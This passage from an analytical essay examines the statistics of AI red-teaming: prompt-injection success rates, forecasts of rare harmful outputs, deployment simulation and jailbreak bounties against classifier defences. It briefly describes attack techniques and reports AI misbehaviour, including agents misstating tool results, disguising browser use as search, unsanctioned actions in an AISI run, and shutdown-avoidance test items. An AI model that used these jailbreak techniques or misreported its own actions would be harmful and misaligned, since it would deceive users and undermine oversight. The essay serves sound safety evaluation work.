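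If the attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 99% chance within a hundred. These predictions are slightly too high for ten attempts and far too high for a hundred.

The most natural explanation is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If no attack ever works on 37% of tasks, and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, the expected results match the reported figures almost exactly.

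| Attempts | Reported success rate | If all attempts were independent | If 37% of tasks were immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The good fit doesn't prove that any task is immune, because a curve that seems to level off at a hundred attempts may still be rising slowly. If attacks on the resistant tasks succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, the overall success rate after a hundred attempts would be less than half a percentage point higher than if those tasks were immune, a difference too small to notice. After 10,000 attempts, however, the attacker would succeed in about 86% of all tasks instead of 63%.

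A small test is more informative if the tester spreads the attempts across many tasks. In this example, a tester who makes 100 attempts on a single task has a 37% chance of seeing no successes, because the task may be one of the resistant ones. A tester who makes one attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen tasks has less than a 1% chance. Both could truthfully report 100 attempts without a success, but only the second could apply the rule of three to the model's average failure rate.

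In another test in the Opus 4.5 card, an automated attacker had up to 200 attempts to hijack the model while it operated a computer. With extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason for longer before it acts, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack. The other success rates after 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. With 200 attempts at each, or 2,800 in total, the rule of three would put the failure rate per attempt below about 0.1%. But for the share of new scenarios the attacker could break, the sample size is 14 and the upper bound is 19%.

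When the same model ran without extended thinking, 0.71% of single attempts succeeded, but the attacker broke 4 of the 14 scenarios (28.6%) within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have broken 76% of the scenarios. Again, the successes seem to have come mostly from a few weak spots.

Attackers also learn, which has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on the first attempt, and that chance rises by one percentage point with each attempt, reaching 10% on the tenth. The attacker then has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with less than 10% if the chance had stayed at 1% for every attempt. A clean result against beginners, or against a fixed list of old attacks, would lead testers to badly underestimate this attacker. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed datasets of known attacks can give "a false sense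 of security", and that determined attackers with enough time will probably do better than the benchmark suggests.

The automated attacker in the computer-use test used earlier results to improve its attacks, but its success rate after 200 attempts still fell well short of the rate predicted by assuming that attempts are independent. The same happened in a coding test, where the success rate against Opus 4.5 without extended thinking rose from 0.7% after one attempt to 17.5% after 200. The predicted rate was 75%. On these tests, the differences between scenarios seem to have outweighed whatever the attacker learned, though a more inventive attacker might reverse that.

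*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives success rates for a newer model, Claude Opus 5, of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% within 15, on another prompt-injection benchmark. If the attempts were independent, the rate within 15 would be 3.0%. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 0.5% to 5.5%, against a prediction of 7.2%. The predictions are again too high, but by much less than for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. This is expected, because 15 attempts are far too few to exhaust even the weak spots. We also can't tell from these figures where the success rate for Opus 5 would level off.

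AISI's July runs were also linked because one agent left material online that later agents found and reused. AISI traces most of the unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity. The ten affected runs were therefore not independent, and if the earliest had gone differently, several of the later ones might have been clean. Such clustering makes the true rate harder to estimate, and it would usually give a short block of consecutive runs a higher chance of missing the behaviour than the 43% calculated above.

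### What a small test can prove

A single confirmed failure proves that the model can fail in that way. No number of clean runs can change that, although a later fix may make the finding obsolete. AISI said that it could not yet tell how likely the July behaviour was in other contexts, but that it was "possible, sustained, and new". One run would have been enough to show this, and AISI had a handful.

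Automated graders make mistakes. To grade attacks on Opus 4.5 in a web browser, Anthropic used a model that caught nearly every successful attack but sometimes flagged attacks that had failed. With such a grader, someone should check a reported success by hand before treating it as proof. A report of no successful attacks is a fairly trustworthy record of what happened in the test.

One failure also tells us very little about frequency. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs was affected, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 7, even assuming the runs were independent. This uncertainty hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to investigate, but it matters a great deal to one deciding whether the model is fit for a million users.

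A clean result only limits how high the failure rate is likely to be under the test's conditions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which is much stronger evidence than the same result in 14. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed. That bound applies to scenarios like those in the test and to attackers about as skilled as Anthropic's, so it would not cover a more skilled attacker or a browser connected to tools that the test left out.

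A test that finds no successful attacks in one setting can give a misleading picture of how vulnerable the model is in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded without safeguards, and the success rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts.

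Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack in the computer-use test, but its successor, Opus 4.6, did poorly. Anthropic had promised to develop stronger attacks after the Opus 4.5 result, so the difference may reflect a weaker model, a better attacker or both. The finding of zero successful attacks applied only to Opus 4.5 against the attacker used in that test.

Training can also make a clean result weaker evidence. If a developer finds a failure, trains the model on it and then repeats the same test, a clean result may show only that the model has learned those examples. The rule of three would then not apply to new attempts. Developers therefore have a good reason to hold some tests back until training has finished. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to identify which alignment tests it had built after training. The revision also cautions that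 the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Finally, each bound applies only to the kind of failure the testers looked for. AISI drew on earlier incidents when it designed the September simulation, and it recommends doing so on a larger scale. But it calls detecting novel failures, ones that no previous model has shown, an "urgent and open technical question". Before July, AISI could have made thousands of runs without recording any failures of this kind, because nobody was looking for them.

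## Can a small sample forecast failures among millions of uses?

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on their rate. Elicitation probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to comply with each prompt, are more informative. Two prompts may both draw a refusal, although the model would comply with one of them once in a thousand answers and with the other once in a billion. A tester who measures these probabilities can tell such prompts apart and estimate how likely the model would be to comply with the worst prompt in a set a hundred times as large.

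Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

### Extending a line from the near misses

The method has four steps:

1. Draw test prompts at random from the kind of prompt the model will meet in use, and estimate each one's elicitation probability *p*.
2. Turn each *p* into a score, *s* = −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p*, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can never be an impossible number.
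3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share *S* of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *as* + *b*. The slope *a* is negative because fewer prompts reach the higher scores.
4. Extend the line to a much smaller share than the test could observe.

The worst of *n* prompts sits at roughly the top 1/*n*. Putting *S* = 1/*n* into the line gives −ln *n* = *as* + *b*, so the forecast score is *s* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. (The published formula mistakenly has a minus sign in front of *b*.) The score converts back into a probability through −ln *p* = e^(−*s*). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, which is below 1.

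Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that the top 1% have an elicitation probability *p* of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% at least 0.001. Between these two points, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The forecast assumes that it keeps falling by a quarter each time the top fraction becomes ten times smaller.

| Share of prompts | Number of prompts in which to expect one | −ln *p* | *p* | Basis |
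|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | Test |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Test |
| Top 0.01% | 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore succeed about 2% of the time, twenty times as often as the worst prompt in the test. The line here has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4. With the misprinted sign, these values would put the worst prompt's success rate at 99%, so the sign is worth checking when implementing the formula.

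A developer may care less about the worst prompt than about the chance of any failure. If users send 100,000 such prompts and get one answer to each, the top 1% of prompts would produce about 0.5 failures on average, by the same line. The chance of at least one failure would be roughly 40%, although no single prompt is likely to cause one. With a million prompts, a failure would be almost certain.

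The example also shows how fragile the forecast is. If the tester had measured 0.002 instead of 0.001 for the top 0.1%, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would have been 6%. At 0.0005, it would have been 0.6%. A twofold error in one measurement becomes a three- or fourfold error when the forecast is extended to a sample 100 times larger. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two helps, but those ten are still the most extreme prompts in one random sample.

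Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. It shows that the largest values in samples from many different distributions tend towards one of three shapes. In the upper tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln *S* falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores behave this way, and argue for this by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The analogy is suggestive but not a proof, so the main evidence for the method is how accurate its forecasts were.

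### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, the researchers had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out a key fact about producing or handling it. They discarded prompts that already contained the answer. They then used small test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others, which stood in for real use. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

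Sampling thousands of answers to every prompt would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers chose one target sentence per substance and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. This takes a single pass through the model. But it measures only the chance of that exact sentence, and a model can state the same dangerous fact in many other ways.

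Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these last two figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average gap between forecast and truth was below 0.02, so many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, where even a large ratio makes no practical difference.

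As a simpler baseline, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and extended it. Its forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude and were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. Low forecasts are a safety concern because they may lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

The baseline did even worse at forecasting how many prompts would work routinely, for example more than half the time. Its average error was a factor of more than 4,000, compared with about six for the tail method. It also became less accurate as the number of test prompts grew, probably because most test prompts are ordinary, and a curve that fits them better does not necessarily fit the few dangerous ones.

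In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key term. They used only substances for which no early prompt had worked more than half the time. Forecasts for the worst of up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about three when assuming that no prompt would be worse than the worst one in the test. When the larger set contained a prompt that worked more than half the time but the test did not, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The errors were smaller partly because the extrapolation was shorter, and partly because the probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for a forecast to miss by a large factor.

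The method also worked for behaviour that no attacker had asked for. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, using 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a business writes for its chatbot). Forecasts for the system prompt most likely to produce the bad choice were off by about 15% on average, compared with about 30% for the baseline. But when the researchers averaged over ten questions at a time, the two methods performed about equally well. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what an agent would do with real permissions.

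None of these experiments covered more than about three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would span six, and checking such a forecast would require generating a billion prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far because it means only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They may be right, but in the fragile example above, a twofold error became fourfold over only two orders of magnitude.

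### Measuring rare answers at lower cost

The tail method needs reliable elicitation probabilities, which the single-sentence shortcut only roughly approximates. If a prompt succeeds once in 10,000 answers, a tester needs tens of thousands of answers to that prompt to see more than a few successes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of answers needed by using *importance sampling*, a standard technique for rare events.

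The tester first makes an unsafe version of the model. The difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction linked to refusal. Partly removing this direction as the model runs makes it much more likely to comply with harmful requests, without any retraining. The tester then samples answers from the unsafe version, picks out the harmful ones, and weights each in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it.

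For example, suppose the twin complies half the time and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely to come from the twin as from the original. Out of 500 answers from the twin, 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 answers, an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no failures about 95% of the time.

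If the twin differs too much from the original, a few answers with huge weights will dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blend the twin's word choices with the original's, or have the twin write only the opening of an answer and the original write the rest. They choose the settings that work best on a tenth of the test requests.

The main data came from putting 313 forbidden requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. After 10,000 random answers per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. The number of answers also affected which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more of them once each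 request had received over 1,000 answers.

Importance sampling reached similar accuracy to estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. On two sets of 20 harmless questions that could lead the models to flatter the user or invent facts, it did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviour.

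These checks cover only probabilities large enough to detect with 10,000 samples, and the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in those samples. The method sometimes gives far smaller estimates. It put the chance that Phi-4 would answer one request about humiliating someone over their gender at 5 in a trillion, and no experiment has verified an estimate that small.

It may not matter much, because the same figure changed greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases each for 309 of the requests. The most dangerous paraphrase of the humiliation request had a probability of 1.5 in 1,000. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. A tester who measures one wording precisely can therefore still misjudge the risk when a user words the same request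 differently.

The researchers also tested forecasts across wordings, using 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst case among the rest. If *F* is the share of tested prompts whose probability is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. The predictions matched the results well. But if the paraphrases were split at random, nearly every request would have had wordings in both groups, so this tested new wordings more than new requests. The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the tested prompts. It gives zero chance of a prompt worse than the worst one tested, which is the case Jones and colleagues set out to forecast.

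The two methods would work well together, since importance sampling could supply the probabilities that the tail line extends. Angell and colleagues suggest this combination but did not test it. Their technique requires access to the model's parameters, which developers have for their own models but outside testers ordinarily lack. They also left out multi-turn conversations and models that reason before answering, which together cover most frontier use.

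### Replaying real conversations

Both methods start from prompts that a tester has chosen, whereas OpenAI starts from what its users have already typed. It replays real conversations to compare versions of a model, and it also uses the failure rate in the new model's answers as a forecast. The company first called this "production evaluations" and now calls it *deployment simulation*. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has used the method to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform release decisions.

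*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. The team took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, cut each one off at a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next answer. An automated audit searched these answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and another model graded them for 20 known kinds. After release, the team applied the same graders to real traffic to compare each forecast with what had happened.

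In the most careful comparison, they simulated GPT-5.4's answers using conversations from GPT-5.2. The table shows the number of cases per 100,000 answers for seven of the 20 categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
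| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating "facts" that its reasoning had marked as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were excellent. OpenAI would have known before release that lying about tools was about to triple. The last forecast was for *calculator hacking*, which means using the web browser to do sums while presenting this to the user as a search. It was too low by a factor of 21. In a million answers, OpenAI would have expected 17 cases and got about 350. The forecast was also too low in eight of the 11 categories of disallowed or sensitive content, and underestimating is the less safe kind of error.

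Across three releases, the simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes and the usual test predicted seven. These predictions are useful to a developer deciding whether a new model is worse than the old one.

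However, a much cruder forecast did about as well for GPT-5.4. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 was more accurate than the simulation in nine of the 20 categories, and the simulation was no better on average. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially and only three of the nine whose rates did not, so its value lies in warning of changes. Nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, though, and a developer who relied on the simulation would also have had some false alarms.

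The timing weakens the evidence a little further. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but these did not beat either rival method by a statistically significant margin. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts clearly beat the one based on difficult prompts, but the margin shrank when the team corrected an error in how they had calculated that rival forecast. Williams and colleagues disclose all of this and do not claim the final result as confirmation.

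They also worked out where the errors came from. When GPT-5.4 replays its own real conversations, its failure rates should match the real ones, so any gap must come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The team suspects the cause was its answer-generating software, which differed from ChatGPT's, and has since changed that software. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Some error would remain because failure rates also varied from week to week under a single model, often by more than they changed from one model to the next.

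Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on things that have since changed. The team made the simulated tool responses more realistic by giving the model that writes them the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Another OpenAI model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Without the added material, it did so only 11.6% of the time. The simulated sessions therefore looked real, at least to that model. Accurate forecasts of agents' behaviour require this realism, but it doesn't show that the forecasts will be as accurate as those for chat.

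Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's logs, so OpenAI also tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, up from 1.75 with recent private data. Using WildChat, OpenAI correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for an auditor to use in a close decision. People who agree to publish their chats probably leave out the sensitive ones, and the collection predates most of today's uses.

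### Failures that the forecasts would miss

The tail line can forecast only more extreme versions of what already appeared in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 uses a completely different kind of trick, which nearly always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one. In the other 98% of cases, the ten highest scores don't reflect the trick, so the forecast leaves it out. Yet 100,000 prompts would have an 86% chance of including at least one.

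A determined attacker makes this worse by studying each refusal and adjusting the next attempt, so the prompts no longer come from the distribution that the tester sampled. Jones and colleagues took their prompts from a fixed source, and no prompt built on the results of earlier ones. They did not study this kind of shift, so their forecasts apply to many users trying similar things, not to one user who improves over repeated attempts.

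Importance sampling can also miss failures. If the original model sometimes does harm in a way that the unsafe version used for sampling rarely does, the samples will usually contain no example of it and the estimate will be too low. Removing the model's tendency to refuse works well for finding answers it normally withholds, but seems less suited to finding subtle sabotage of someone's code, which has little to do with refusing.

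The most obvious limit of replaying conversations is that it can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and a popular chatbot could reach ten million conversations very quickly. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red-teaming, not a substitute.

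The old conversations also lack some of the people and situations that matter most. Nobody in them was attacking the new model or trying out an ability that the old one lacked. The ChatGPT data excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. Each replay stopped after one answer, so it would miss a failure that builds up over hours of work. After having to withdraw the long-running model from internal use, OpenAI concluded that a test should match real use in the length of tasks as well as their kind.

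All these methods depend on a grader that can detect failures. For several kinds of deception, OpenAI's graders check the model's written reasoning for intent. If future models reason less openly, a forecast could fall towards zero while the behaviour stayed just as common. The check after release would not reveal this, because it uses the same graders.

Williams and colleagues suggest finding rarer failures by replaying the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting the failure rates for that bias. OpenAI's LASER method also picks out conversations worth evaluating, but without such a correction it would reveal failures without showing how common they are. Jones and colleagues propose continuing the forecast after release. A developer would track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how much longer the model could run before a serious failure became likely.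 This forecast could adapt to changes in user behaviour, but the model would already be public.

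## What do large campaigns find that small teams miss, and at what cost?

Forecasts from a small sample leave out tricks that nobody has tried. Large campaigns can find them because hundreds of people invent attacks, read the refusals and try again. The fairest test of a large campaign's value would have a small team and a large crowd attack the same model under the same rules. The closest comparison is between two exercises that Anthropic ran on one type of defence, the first by invitation and the second open to the public.

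### An invited bounty and a public test

The defence consists of *classifiers*, separate models that screen users' messages and the chatbot's answers. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. It then had a language model generate examples of both kinds and trained the classifiers on them. The classifier that screens answers reads them as the chatbot writes, so it can cut an answer off halfway.

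*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports on the invited programme. Anthropic's web post of the same title (2025) adds the results of the public test, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants in both had to find a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that draws detailed answers to every question on a list about weapons.

| | Invited bounty | Public test |
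|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Output | 113 reports | More than 300,000 chats |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | For most of the programme, one retry after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader |
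| Prizes paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The public test had more participants than the bounty but probably didn't involve more hours of work. Anthropic usually describes the bounty as "over 3,000 hours", which is close to the bottom of its own estimate, and the middle of that estimate is higher than the figure for the public test. The count of 339 participants in the public test may be too low, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, which would leave out everyone who tried and failed.

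One success is also weak evidence that the public did better. If both defences allowed one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the bounty's 4,720 hours would still have produced none about 28% of the time.

The two defences were probably not equally hard to break. The bounty's participants attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, and a filter that strict is hard to get past. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The public probably attacked this later version, because it was trained to block information on chemical weapons, the subject of the public test. The public also had an automated grader, which Anthropic admits gave quicker feedback than a real criminal could get, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from opening the test to everyone.

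Before the public test, Anthropic had run automated tests on the newer version with about 10,000 generated attack prompts, and 4.4% succeeded. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks. In the public test, however, the winning team of two found one on the sixth or seventh day.

Three other participants got answers to all eight questions. According to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, the company that ran the bounties, one used a borderline-universal method and the other two combined several jailbreaks. Combining several jailbreaks would presumably serve a criminal as well as using a single one.

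The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thought a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The bounty produced such methods. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives, although none answered more than five in full detail.

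Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because, it argues, making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of ten full answers is 0.6%. The argument is fair for novices but weaker for someone who needs help with only two of the steps, or who can look up the rest.

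The bounty also exposed faults outside the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that its software was letting through up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A small team that tested only the classifier would have missed this fault, however many prompts it tried. Other participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, either by rewording questions until the questions sounded harmless or by drawing out answers so long that some of the expected details were bound to appear.

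### Later versions of the same defence

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two general weaknesses that further testing revealed in this design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier checking only the answer would not flag it. Anthropic responded by having one classifier check the answer together with the question.

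The company then ran bounties on successive versions. It counted an attack as a high-risk finding if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| Version | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
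| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap first screen added | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Even against the weakest version, 300 queries would have had only about a 0.6% chance of producing a high-risk finding, so estimating these rates required a much larger campaign.

The bounty was barely large enough to compare the versions. At the weakest version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If the final version were only as good as the one before it, one or none would occur nearly half the time. The final version is therefore probably better than the original design, but the bounty is very weak evidence that it is better than the version just before it.

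The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence. The original design produced one universal jailbreak per 174,000 queries, and at that rate there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing none in 198,000 queries. For the last two versions, Anthropic also raised the top prize to $35,000, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and replaced four of the eight questions. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the low rates a little more impressive.

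A crowd's failure to find a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Participants sent 569,000 queries to the version with the low-compute first screen without finding one. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Nearly two million attacks on agents

Competitions against agents record far more successes, partly because an attempt succeeds if the agent breaks a single rule. The largest by number of attempts is the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which Gray Swan hosted from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, several of them unreleased. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

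The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that could look up patients, and the attacker had to make it reveal somebody else's records. Attackers either messaged the agent directly or used prompt injections. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario.

Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is a rate of 3.4%. Their rate counts user sessions rather than attempts, and one session can presumably contain several attempts. If 12.7% of all sessions had succeeded, there would have been about 490,000 sessions, averaging three or four attempts each.

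Even that is only a rough reconstruction, because an average of several rates can differ from the overall rate. Suppose attackers succeed in 5% of 900 sessions with one model and 45% of 100 sessions with another. The average of the two rates is 25%, but the attackers succeeded in only 9% of the 1,000 sessions.

The best-known result from the challenge is that most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 queries. Zou and colleagues got this result by replaying 4,700 attacks, which they had selected from the campaign's successes using a stricter judge. A small team starting fresh would not have these attacks, so the result does not show that it could break the agents as quickly.

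If each new attempt by such a team had the campaign's average success rate of 3.4%, ten attempts would break a given scenario about 30% of the time, and a hundred would break it about 97% of the time. Both figures assume that attempts are independent and that all models and scenarios are equally weak. The prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how wrong that assumption can be. The average also includes participants who had been practising for weeks.

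The replay does suggest that once a crowd has found a good set of attacks, anyone who has the set can break most agents quickly. The same attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition. It may therefore make sense for developers to run a large campaign occasionally to find attacks, and have a small team replay them on each new checkpoint.

Some of the 62,000 successes are false and give no cause for concern. One task was to make an agent speak French against its instructions, and a participant had it repeat the word "week-end" a hundred times. Another task required an agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, and a participant told it that the vials were ten times as concentrated, so the higher price seemed fair. The automated judges counted both attempts as successes. Zou and colleagues found such cases by reading a subset of the entries, so the share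 of false successes in the whole set is uncertain.

### A second competition, read closely

Gray Swan's later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena tested only hidden instructions. In most scenarios, the attack also had to keep the agent's final message from revealing it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

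An attempt here was one chat, whether or not the participant submitted it for judging. Participants submitted only about 68,000 chats, typically after seeing the agent do something promising. The overall success rate is therefore 3.2% per chat but 12.8% per submission.

Anthropic proposed the competition and its models performed best, but participants saw only randomised model names, which reduces the concern about bias. Attacks were easier than they would be in ordinary use, because attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters, so the rates describe the models alone.

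For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. The crowd did not run out of working attacks or become dramatically better over the competition as a whole. Several models did show a steeper rise somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, long after a test of a few hundred attempts would have stopped. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

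The crowd made about 12,000 attempts against the strongest model, Opus 4.5. Only around 60 succeeded, and they broke the model in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues selected 44 of those few successful attacks and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, practically never worked on Opus 4.5. A team that practises on an easy target can therefore collect many attacks and learn almost nothing about a hard one.

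**Measured by effort, the competition was closer to a team of 50 than to a crowd of 464.** The 50 most active participants made roughly 88% of the attempts and had roughly 88% of the successes. They averaged about 150 successes each, compared with two or three for each of the other 414.

The organisers could not have invited only the fifty, because they did not know beforehand who those people would be. Less successful entrants also cost very little when most of the prize money goes to people who succeed, so an open competition is partly a way of finding good attackers.

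Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between how often attacks on a model succeeded and how many people attacked it. They reasonably argue that the weaker models did not simply get more attention. But most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, a range too narrow to show whether 150 people find more than 15, which a developer would want to know when choosing the size of a test.

### More successes, or more kinds of failure?

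The number of successful attacks in a campaign can keep rising even when nobody has a new idea. The Arena's organisers removed exact copies, but an attacker could change a few words and score again.

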